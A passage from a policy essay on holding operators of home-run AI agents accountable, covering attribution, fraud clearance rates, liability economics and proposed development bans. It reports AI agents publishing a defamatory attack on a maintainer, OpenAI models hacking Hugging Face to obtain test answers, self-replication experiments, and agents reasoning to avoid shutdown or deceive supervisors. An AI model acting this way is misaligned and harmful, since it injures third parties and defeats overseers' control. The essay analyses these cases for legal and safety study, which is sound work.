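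Europol's announcement did not name an image model, so it is unknown whether the Danish suspect used an open-weight model or ran it on his own computer. It also did not explain how police first found him. After that, his website was probably the best source of leads, since a site with payments and passwords produces a list of customers. Investigators also passed leads between countries. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* describes how police in Banja Luka, Bosnia, identified one man from information Europol sent them.

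Cumberland's 273 suspects are weaker evidence about local AI users than they appear, because many may only have bought or passed on images and never run a model. Europol said that the lack of national laws against such images made the investigation "exceptionally challenging", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*, but better tracing would not have solved that problem. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, did describe an attribution problem in LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown on AI-generated child sex abuse*, saying that offenders become harder to identify as the amount of material grows.

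### The operator nobody named

In the closest known case to the home agent, the operator stayed anonymous. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project required a human contributor. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on his character.

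Shambaugh tried to work out who or what had written the attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he plotted the account's activity on GitHub, the site where the library's volunteers work on its code. The account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that an agent was at work, but it revealed almost nothing about the operator. Investigators can sometimes guess a suspect's time zone from the hours they keep, but this agent ran day and night. Shambaugh thought the daily pattern in its activity mostly showed when American users were awake, because much of what it did was a response to other people.

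The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. Shambaugh's follow-up post, republished as the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator's statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw inside a virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software) with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after it published the attack.

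Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. He had little evidence beyond the public activity and a statement that couldn't be verified. A court would have the same difficulty deciding what the operator knew, unless it could get the agent's logs.

The operator didn't name the models, so it is unknown whether any was open-weight. It is also unknown whether the virtual machine was on the operator's own computer. The reference to providers suggests that at least some of the models ran on companies' servers, so AI companies probably held records that could have identified this operator. They would not have such records for someone who ran everything at home.

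Those records were no use to Shambaugh without a court's help. Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, interviewed him that March, when the operator was still anonymous. Shambaugh said someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, subpoena Google about the account, and follow whatever that turned up, and then "maybe you track them down". American courts generally want evidence of a valid legal claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and Shambaugh didn't think the post was libellous. He had found some clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt. Somebody with the legal power to demand the records, and a reason to use it, may well have been able to trace the operator.

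Human offenders often leave more clues to their identity than agents do. In January 2017 the journalist Brian Krebs identified the main creator of Mirai, software that hijacked household devices and used them to knock websites offline. Krebs reported spending hundreds of hours on the work, much of it on connections between people and on information planted to mislead (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017). The man he named pleaded guilty that December. Krebs could draw on years of rivalries and boasts on online forums. An agent with new accounts has no such history, and it writes in its own style rather than its operator's. Shambaugh noticed the difference when the operator finally wrote a post personally, with spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe.

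### When a company has the logs

AI companies that host models can detect misuse without waiting for a victim to complain. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. It banned the accounts and gave technical details to the authorities. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it had noticed in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. Over ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the targets and the authorities. Both cases involved closed models running on Anthropic's service.

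Neither report publicly named an individual. A company account doesn't reliably identify a person, because people can sign up with false details and stolen cards, or buy access through a reseller. Anthropic could spot a pattern that no single victim could see and cut off the accounts, which is the advantage Narayanan and Kapoor see in closed models. But the November campaign had already succeeded against a few targets, so hosting a model doesn't guarantee early detection.

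The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little a victim may be able to learn by itself. The company's security team recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI to reconstruct the order of events and list the passwords and keys involved. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the company didn't know which model was responsible, and that it might have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Hugging Face also didn't know who was behind the break-in when it brought in outside specialists and reported it to law enforcement.

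Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. They were closed and ran in OpenAI's research environment, so OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. It knew what task the models had been given, could explain why they targeted Hugging Face, and later deactivated the prototype.

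According to OpenAI's updates, the models had used publicly exposed passwords to get into four accounts on other online services, and they relayed outgoing traffic through one of them. Someone tracing that traffic back from Hugging Face would first have reached the account of an uninvolved customer. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that anybody told the models to disguise their route. An agent that needs a relay to reach its goal can, as a side effect, make its operator harder to find, even if the operator has taken no precautions.

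Schnapper-Casteras's Atlantic Council piece took the incident as evidence that AI risks don't divide neatly into open and closed. That is right about where an attack can come from, but whether the model was open or closed made a large difference to attribution. If someone had run the same attack from a private machine with an open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had its 17,000 records, but nobody else would have had a log to check. A private operator who recognized their own agent in the news would also have good reason to keep quiet, because they could be prosecuted if they came forward.

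### How often do police find online offenders?

No official statistics separate crimes committed with AI agents from other online crime, let alone those involving local models. The nearest substitute is the general figures for how often fraud and hacking offenders are found, and these are low.

In England and Wales, the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* counted 1,225,778 fraud offences in the year to March 2025. The national fraud bureau sent about 4% of them, 50,715, to local police forces to investigate. Police recorded 5,530 charges or court summonses for fraud that year, so

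$$\frac{5{,}530}{1{,}225{,}778} \approx 0.45\%$$

which is roughly one for every 220 recorded offences. For violence, theft and other crimes with a direct victim, the figure was 6.3%. Hacking and related offences did no better than fraud at the referral stage, with 2,202 sent to forces out of 55,576.

The Home Office gives several reasons for the low fraud figure. Offenders often work in gangs and from other countries, and anonymous online crimes leave little physical evidence such as camera footage. The bureau refers a case only if there is a viable lead. These are the latest figures because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) left out its fraud chapter while the police switched to a new reporting system.

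The 0.45% is a rough figure. The charges recorded in one year may relate to frauds from earlier years, and the Home Office can't yet match fraud reports to their outcomes. Some agencies that lead fraud investigations don't have to report their results, which makes the rate look too low. Banks and other industry bodies supplied about three quarters of the recorded offences. Counting only the 299,046 reported through Action Fraud, the public reporting centre, raises the rate to about 1.8%.

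Other adjustments lower the charge rate. The Office for National Statistics estimated from a survey that people in England and Wales experienced 4.2 million frauds that year, most of which never reached the official count. Measured against that total, the charge rate is about 0.13%, and not every charge leads to a conviction. Because one suspect can be responsible for hundreds of frauds, the share of offences that police solve is also not the same as the share of offenders they catch.

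German police report solving a much larger share of cybercrimes, but they count a case as solved once they have identified a suspect, which is a lower bar than a charge. By that measure, they solved just under a third of the 131,391 cybercrimes recorded as committed from within the country in 2024, according to heise online's *Crime statistics*. That rate excludes another 201,877 cybercrimes committed from abroad. If police solved none of those, the overall rate would be about one in eight.

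The excluded category also includes offences where the offender's location is unknown. The Bavarian Interior Ministry (2026) gives an example close to the home agent case, a fraudulent website run from abroad that takes money for goods and never delivers them. Bavaria counted 108,976 offences from abroad or an unknown place in 2025, about three quarters of them committed over the internet, and none affected its published success rate. The statistic meant to measure how well police trace people may therefore leave out frauds whose origin they can't determine.

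Solving these cases may also be getting harder. In the German state of Saxony, the share of cybercrimes that police solved fell from 54.8% in 2021 to 35.7% in 2025, according to Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime*. Recorded cases rose by about a third over those years, while the number solved fell by 14%. The Austrian Bundeskriminalamt (2026) reported a smaller decline in Austria. AI might be contributing, but these figures don't isolate its effect from other changes. Low solve rates weaken the threat of punishment that use-based law relies on.

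### Why the solved cases mislead

Anderegg's case proves that police can catch someone who uses a local model. It can't show what share they catch, because the people they miss don't appear in court records, a problem known as selection bias.

The people police catch are also likely to be more careless than most offenders. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people misuse local models, of whom 100 are careless and 900 are careful, and police catch 40% of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones. Of the 49 people arrested, 40 would be careless. Anyone who read the 49 case files would learn about offenders who sent evidence to strangers or used their own internet connection, and might conclude that offenders nearly always give themselves away, even though police had caught fewer than 5% of them. Anderegg fits this pattern, since his discovery depended on one day of messages over a service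 that could read them.

Counts of crimes committed with local models have a further bias, because they will rarely include unsolved cases. Police learned how Anderegg made his images by reading his messages and searching his laptop. Without that kind of evidence, people usually can't tell whether a model was local. Even Hugging Face couldn't, with a detailed record of the attack. Many victims won't know that AI was involved, because a fraudulent email from an agent looks much like one from a person.

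Publicity can distort the picture in the other direction. The matplotlib case became famous partly because nobody knew who was responsible, and a case in which the police quickly traced the operator would attract less attention. The known cases are too few to establish how often local operators escape, but the traces that have led to people so far came from what the operators sent or sold to others.

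### Following the home agent's money

The agent told to make as much money as it can has to receive the money somewhere. Banks and payment companies generally have to check who their customers are, so the payments would probably be the best lead. An operator who expected an honest profit might well have connected the agent to their own bank account. Police could then identify them without tracing a network address, so running the model at home would have given them little protection.

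An operator who planned to stay anonymous could use an account in someone else's name or take payment in cryptocurrency. Investigators might still trace them when they tried to spend the proceeds, but this would take longer, and the trail might end in another country. An agent that isn't meant to make money may leave no financial trail. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to contribute to scientific software, and its attack on Shambaugh required no payment. Shambaugh proposes rules that would let people trace an agent to its owner, which would be a reform of use-based law.

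A maximizing agent also makes its operator easier to find in one respect, because it keeps going. If each fraudulent sale has an independent chance $p$ of leaving a usable clue, the chance of at least one clue after $n$ sales is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sale has a 1% chance of exposing the operator, the chance of at least one exposure over 200 sales is about 87%. The chances aren't really independent, though, because a VPN or a false bank account protects the operator in every sale, so the calculation fits a careless operator much better than a careful one.

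Someone also has to notice that the 200 sales were made by the same seller. The English fraud bureau tries to link reports that appear to share a suspect, and a repeated account number would help. But if 200 people in a dozen countries lose $250 each, for a total of $50,000, many won't report it, and those who do will mostly report to different authorities. In the English survey, 70% of fraud victims who lost money lost less than £250. Each report describes a small loss to an unknown seller, and police seldom investigate such cases, so the operator could remain unidentified even if the bank account is in their own name.

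## When does punishment after the harm deter, and when is it too late?

Punishment can deter people even if most offenders escape. A bus company that checks one passenger in fifty can get nearly everyone to pay by setting the fine at more than fifty times the fare. A severe enough penalty could in principle deter people who run agents at home, even though they are hard to find. But it won't deter an operator with little to lose, and it comes too late if the damage can't be repaired or the agent can keep running without its operator.

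### The expected cost of an offence

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay by the economist Gary Becker that first appeared in 1968, treats crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than they would from spending the same time and money on something else. Suppose the offence brings a gain $G$, the chance of conviction is $p$, and the penalty is as bad for the offender as losing $F$. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk will offend if

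$$G > pF$$

By this formula, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of conviction, and raising a fine is much cheaper than hiring more police. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally think the chance of conviction matters more. In his model, this is true only if offenders enjoy taking risks. Another possible explanation is that offenders give little weight to the later years of a long sentence.

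In England and Wales, there is about one charge for every 220 recorded frauds. At that rate, a deliberate fraudster might reason that a single $250 fraud is worth committing unless the penalty is as bad as losing $55,000. But the person who told an agent to make as much money as possible never considered whether to commit fraud. They only decided whether to bother setting a limit or reading the agent's messages.

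The law can influence that decision only if the operator has some idea that the agent might hurt someone. An operator who puts the chance of harm at zero expects no penalty, however severe the one in the statute. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article about identifying AI agents for legal purposes, adds that liability deters nothing if the person responsible couldn't practicably have prevented the harm. The home operator could have prevented the fraud by reading a few emails, so news of other operators losing in court might well make similar operators more careful.

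### Shavell's four tests

A legislature can make people pay for the harm they cause, or it can require precautions in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, gives four considerations for choosing between them:

- whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk
- whether the people who cause harm could pay for it in full
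- whether they might escape being sued
- what each system costs to run

For home agents, after-the-fact law is cheaper to run than inspection. Courts act only when something goes wrong, and most home agents probably never harm anyone. Inspecting all of them would be expensive and would mean entering people's homes. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues more generally that lawsuits may be a cheaper way to control very unlikely events, because rules take a lot of time and money to write and enforce.

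Knowledge of the risk also partly favours after-the-fact law. The operator knows what the agent is for, which accounts it can use and how much money passes through them. A regulator doesn't, and a single rule for all agents would probably be too strict for one that sorts holiday photographs and too lax for one that sells to strangers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a similar argument about AI companies in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He says that under liability the government doesn't have to know which steps would make a system safe, because the companies have a reason to find out. But a hobbyist, unlike a company, has no researchers who can find out. The knowledge test therefore supports holding operators liable for the goals they set and for poor supervision, but not relying on them to discover faults in the model.

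The other two tests mostly count against after-the-fact law, though how much depends on the size of the harm. Many operators could repay $50,000, but if that loss is split among 200 victims at $250 each, the victims are unlikely to hire lawyers and the operator will probably never face a claim. If a single company loses $2,000,000, it will hire lawyers and the police will take an interest, but few private individuals could pay. After-the-fact law works best between these extremes. If an agent wipes a shop's stock records and the owner loses $20,000, the loss is worth suing over and many people could pay it.

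Shavell thought it broadly sensible that the law leaves ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. The harm is like an ordinary accident when an AI agent damages one neighbour's files, but more like pollution when it takes a little money from thousands of strangers, because each loss is small and hard to trace.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for distinguishing defendants who can't be found from defendants who can't pay, which economists used to treat as much the same problem. The distinction matters for home agents because larger damages can make up for a low chance of finding the operator, but they can't make an operator pay money they don't have.

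### Who would take a $1,000 precaution?

Suppose an operator can limit an agent by capping its income and requiring approval before it takes a payment. The limits cost the operator $1,000, mostly in income the agent no longer earns. They cut the chance that the agent causes $2,000,000 of harm from 2% to 0.2%. The figures are invented. The expected benefit to society is

$$(0.02 - 0.002) \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$36{,}000$$

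so the operator clearly ought to take the precaution. But the operator's own benefit is only the reduction in the damages they expect to pay. If the authorities identify the operator with probability $q$, and the operator owns $A$, that benefit is

$$0.018 \times q \times \min(\$2{,}000{,}000,\ A)$$

The term "judgment-proof" comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and describes a defendant too poor to pay for all the harm they cause. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way.

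| Operator's wealth | How often the authorities identify them | Saving in expected damages | Worth $1,000 to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000,000 or more | Always | $36,000 | Yes |
| $2,000,000 or more | 5% of the time | $1,800 | Yes |
| $50,000 | Always | $900 | No |
| $50,000 | 5% of the time | $45 | No |

Both rich operators take the precaution, but the one who usually escapes punishment takes it only because it is cheap. That operator would refuse to spend $2,000 on a precaution worth $36,000 to society. The operator who has $50,000 and never escapes does not take the precaution, but would if they owned a little over $55,500. If the authorities found operators only 5% of the time, an operator would need about $1.1 million at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

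These savings assume strict liability, where being careful is no defence. Under negligence law a careful operator owes nothing, so the precaution removes the whole 2% risk of paying damages instead of only 1.8 points of it. For the $50,000 operator who never escapes, the saving rises from $900 to $1,000, so they break even. For the rich operator who usually escapes, it rises to $2,000. Shavell's general model also found that judgment-proof people have more reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell who was careful, and it hardly helps with the $50,000 operator who usually escapes, because they save only $50.

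Poor operators may also run agents that nobody should run. With the precaution, the agent costs society $5,000 on average, made up of $1,000 for the limits and $4,000 of remaining expected harm, so it is worth running only if its benefits exceed that. But a $50,000 operator who usually escapes and takes no precaution expects to pay only

$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times \$50{,}000 = \$50$$

in damages. They would happily run the agent to earn $500, even though it imposes $40,000 of expected harm on other people. Negligence law doesn't fully solve this problem even for people who can pay, since careful operators don't have to pay for the harm that remains.

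Voluntary insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Under strict liability, a fairly priced policy covering the full $2,000,000 would cost a careful operator $4,000. If the operator owns $50,000, about $3,900 of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell concluded that people with few assets often have no reason to buy such cover unless the law requires it.

### What larger damages and prison would change

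If courts catch one wrongdoer in twenty, the standard economic remedy is to multiply damages by twenty. For an operator who usually escapes but can pay $40 million, this raises the saving from $1,800 back to $36,000. For an operator who owns only $50,000, the saving stays at $45 whether the court awards $2 million, $40 million or $4 billion.

An operator may stand to lose more than their savings, since courts can also take part of their future wages. But American bankruptcy law generally lets people clear debts for harm they caused by carelessness, unlike debts for fraud or for wilful and malicious injury.

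People who have no money to pay damages can still be imprisoned. Shavell suggests that this threat could make judgment-proof people take more care, though he warns that prison is expensive for society. The sentence needed depends heavily on how often the authorities find the operator. Under strict liability, an operator with $50,000 who escapes 95% of the time would take the precaution only if the penalty were as bad as losing about $1.1 million. Damages account for only $50,000 of that. If the operator would give up $100,000 to avoid a year in prison, the sentence would have to be more than ten years. If the same operator were always caught, about three weeks would be enough.

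Ten years in prison would be far too harsh a penalty for failing to check on a computer program. A court usually couldn't impose it anyway, because fraud requires knowledge or wilful blindness. The threat of prison can therefore deter someone who plans to defraud people with a home agent, but it has little effect on someone who doesn't pay attention to what their agent is doing.

### Weil's punitive damages

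AI companies can be judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. In the AXRP interview, Weil said insurance policies tend to top out at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $10 billion would cover about a thousand deaths. A company has little more to lose in court by risking a million deaths than by risking a few thousand, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

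Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts can already award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. Weil wants them to do so for near misses, where an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been catastrophic.

His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from the people and the other AI system supervising it. The drug injures 100 patients, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

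$$0.002 \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$2{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. A company that expected such judgments would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well as the injuries.

Existing American law would obstruct this. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation. Weil thinks state courts could relax the malice or recklessness requirement themselves, or legislatures could change it.

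The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer safety rules, since a regulator would have to guess earlier and with less evidence. But expert witnesses could easily disagree about the 0.2% figure by a factor of a hundred, which is the difference between the company owing $2 billion and owing $20 million.

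In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil also accepts that the proposal fails if catastrophes come without smaller warnings, because companies would face no lawsuits over near misses and so would have too little reason to reduce the risk. It could also fail if the cheapest way to prevent the small harms did nothing about the large ones. For example, a company might stop its system from lying to patients without making it less likely to deceive its supervisors about something else.

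The proposal doesn't work against an individual. Suppose a jury decides that the home agent's $50,000 fraud also revealed a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The punitive damages would be $1 million, but an operator who owned $50,000 has already spent it all compensating the buyers. Weil intends his punitive damages for cases where the defendant can pay without going bankrupt. Those include harms of billions of dollars when the defendant is a large laboratory, but a hobbyist can pay no more than they own.

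Victims could try to sue the developer instead. Weil told AXRP that if one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells the result, an injured person could potentially sue all of them. In most states, the victim could collect the full amount from any company found liable. He also thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. *Governing AI Agents* suggests assigning liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, which supports looking beyond the operator. The home operator could have prevented the fraud but may be unable to pay for a larger one, while Meta can pay and has some control over how its models behave.

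Suing Meta would turn Weil's proposal into a penalty on development or release, which open-source advocates oppose. That penalty would give publishers of weights a reason to test them, but it could also make publication too risky for a small laboratory. It would also not cover all the harm that open models might cause. Weil gives the example of a published model that helps rival laboratories catch up, which causes the leading companies to rush and release something dangerous. He doesn't think a court could hold the publisher responsible for that, and he says direct regulation of open-source AI may be justified.

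An essay in Lawfare proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other frontier companies should have to cover the rest, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. People who run open-weight models at home have no comparable group of wealthy rivals who could monitor them.

### When the harm can't be undone

The home operator's $50,000 is one two-hundredth of the value American regulators place on a life. Nobody can undo a death, but that alone doesn't rule out after-the-fact law. Every legal system relies heavily on punishment to prevent murder. This works tolerably well because most people don't want to kill anyone, and because a murderer whom the law fails to deter usually kills only one or a few people.

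In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to, but a few people among billions would, and cities would be destroyed. He hypothesizes that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless societies change how they govern themselves. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

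Bostrom blames this vulnerability partly on weak preventive policing and partly on the variety of human motives. Some people would do enormous damage even if they were badly harmed themselves. Punishment can't deter them, because they already accept harm as severe as any the law could threaten.

Careless people add to the danger. Suppose 10 million people run powerful agents, and each has a one-in-10-million chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. Now suppose the threat of punishment persuades nine out of ten operators to eliminate their risk. That would be a great success for a law against fraud, but here it would still leave a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe each year.

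Bostrom's essay gives little support to people who would rather not regulate technology. One of his remedies is to stop some technologies from being developed or spread. Another is policing that could stop almost anyone before they act, which he illustrates with devices that record everyone all the time. He recognizes that such a system could support a tyranny, so the remedy might itself be catastrophic. He presents the hypothesis as a possibility to take seriously and doesn't claim to have proved it.

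Nobody has shown that an open-weight model small enough for a home computer can cause devastation on Bostrom's scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the world would also get some warning. The best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so the closed models, if safe, could help people prepare for dangerous open ones. This argument is about AI systems seizing power, which the essay presents as less of a concern than people misusing them. Six months is enough time to repair much software but probably not to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide, so the argument is weaker for biological weapons.

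### When nobody notices for a year

The home agent took $50,000 in about four weeks. At that rate it would take about $650,000 in a year, even without reinvesting the money in more accounts or computing power. Delay can therefore make an operator judgment-proof, because someone who might have repaid the victims after a month could not repay them after a year if the money was gone.

Delay also makes the operator harder to find, because companies delete old records. Suppose the chance of identifying the rich operator in the worked example falls from 5% to 1%. The saving from the precaution then drops from $1,800 to $360, so even someone who could pay the full $2,000,000 would no longer spend $1,000 on it. If investigators eventually find the operator, it may be too late to prosecute. American federal prosecutors generally have five years to charge someone with fraud.

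Some harm discovered late would continue after the punishment. Suppose someone tells an agent to get as many changes as possible accepted into free software, and it submits thousands of plausible changes that nobody checks properly. Two years later, researchers find serious security flaws in some of the changes, which companies have already copied into their own products. A court could make the operator pay or order them to stop. But each company would still have to find and repair its own copy, and criminals might have been using the flaws all along.

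### Agents that can copy themselves

Police can normally stop an AI agent running on a home computer by seizing the computer. That no longer works if the agent has copied itself to machines the operator doesn't control. Even an operator who confesses and cooperates fully may then be unable to end the harm, so the threat of punishment has to deter them before they start the agent.

An open-weight agent can copy itself more easily than a closed one because its weights are already on the operator's machine. An agent built on a closed model would first have to steal the weights from the company that developed the model.

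Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported the first well-known positive tests of AI self-replication in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024). An open-weight model from Meta made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), Pan's group tested 32 models in another study and found that 11 copied themselves when told, for example, to prevent themselves from being killed. Some had only 14 billion weights, about half as many as Muse Glimmer.

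The UK's AI Security Institute reached a more cautious conclusion in 2025 because it tested more of what an agent would need to survive on its own. Its test, *RepliBench*, also covered whether an agent could obtain money and computing power and keep itself running for long periods. The institute reported that the best model did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts, but no model could do everything required. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The institute judged that the models weren't yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

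In May 2026, Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that its AI agents had broken into test computers and installed working copies of an open-weight model there, without human help after the initial instruction. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19%, depending on the weakness it had to exploit. Some copies then broke into another machine and copied themselves again.

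On the same test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time. Both are closed models, and they were installing copies of Qwen rather than of themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year.

A low success rate is not very reassuring, because an agent can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is over 95%. The better reason for doubt is that the test computers were easy targets. One critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Most office computers and web servers also don't have a graphics card large enough to run a copy of a model with 27 billion weights.

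A further objection, from a 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is that being able to copy itself doesn't make an agent dangerous. The researchers thought its goals, persistence and access to tools and networks mattered much more. By those criteria, a maximizing agent on a home computer has a worrying goal, which more copies of itself would serve, and it probably has fairly good access to both tools and networks.

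Outside tests, no agent is known to have escaped its operator's control permanently by copying itself. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still described full escape as hypothetical in October, although AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of the restricted environments where companies were testing them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major breakouts by early September. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could deactivate the prototype afterwards because it still controlled the model.

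*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI is coming soon, but calls the threat less novel than it seems. That may be because ordinary software has spread beyond its maker's control many times. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He didn't mean it to do damage, but it spread much faster than he expected and made machines across the United States unusable. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

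A court convicted Morris and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage. That rule probably wouldn't cover the home operator, who didn't intend any break-in. Morris's program was also easier to stop than a capable agent would be, because it relied on a few fixed weaknesses. Administrators repaired them and ended the outbreak within days. An agent that can find new weaknesses could keep spreading after such a repair.

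## Would rules on development or release do better?

Rules on development or release apply before anyone downloads a model, so they can work even when the authorities can't find the operator. That makes them better suited than punishment to preventing irreversible harm. But they probably wouldn't have prevented the home agent's fraud, because most of the proposed rules cover only the most capable models, and the home agent runs on a small one.

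### A ban on building long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues make one of the strictest proposals in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024). They want to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to tightly control the resources needed to build them. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

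The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The developer gives the agent a numerical reward for good results, and the agent learns to act in ways that bring more reward. If people can withhold the reward, the agent has a reason to stop them.

An agent gains much more from avoiding shutdown if it plans far ahead. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward for each day it runs, and its operator has a 1% chance of switching it off each day. The agent can expect about 99 days of reward. If it finds a way to cut the daily chance to 0.1%, it can expect about 999. An agent that counts only today's reward would gain less than 1% from the same change, because its chance of earning the reward rises only from 99% to 99.9%.

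Cohen doesn't think tests can identify the dangerous agents, as he explained on a Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, testers must give it either a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which a capable agent may recognize. He expects tests with fake opportunities to work for years and then fail on the first agent that sees through them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent could behave well until a particular date, by which time people would already be using it.

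Cohen and colleagues therefore want the ban to come first, because once an agent has escaped, it may be impossible to correct the mistake. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe. Use-based law, by contrast, leaves an activity alone until somebody causes harm or takes a recognized risk.

To enforce the ban, a legislature would write the definition into law and choose rough measures of capability, such as the computing power used in training. Developers would have to report what they were building. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects even a very good imitation to act about as capably as a person. To cover other countries, he suggests treaties with compliance checks, or restrictions on the hardware.

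The ban would also stop some harmless and useful agents. Cohen accepts this because nobody can yet distinguish precisely between the agents that would escape and those that wouldn't.

### Building an open-ended agent from an ordinary model

The home operator assembled something like a long-term planner from an ordinary model and a free agent program, rather than training one. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar method, in which researchers put an existing language model in a loop with a long-term memory and let it set its own tasks. They note that the overall instruction can be as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

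In 2025 such agents were poor at long projects. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, tracking it and setting prices. Each task was easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Even so, some runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, both now long out of date, outperformed the human baseline.

It isn't clear that a ban on long-term planning agents would cover the home agent. Cohen called the language models of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" because developers used some reinforcement learning but the models' strength came from imitating human text. He said this a few days before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so his exemption for imitators would probably cover fewer models today.

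A legislature could extend the ban to anyone who assembles a long-term planner from existing parts. The home operator would then count as a developer, but the authorities would still have to find them, so this rule on development would have the same weakness as a rule on use.

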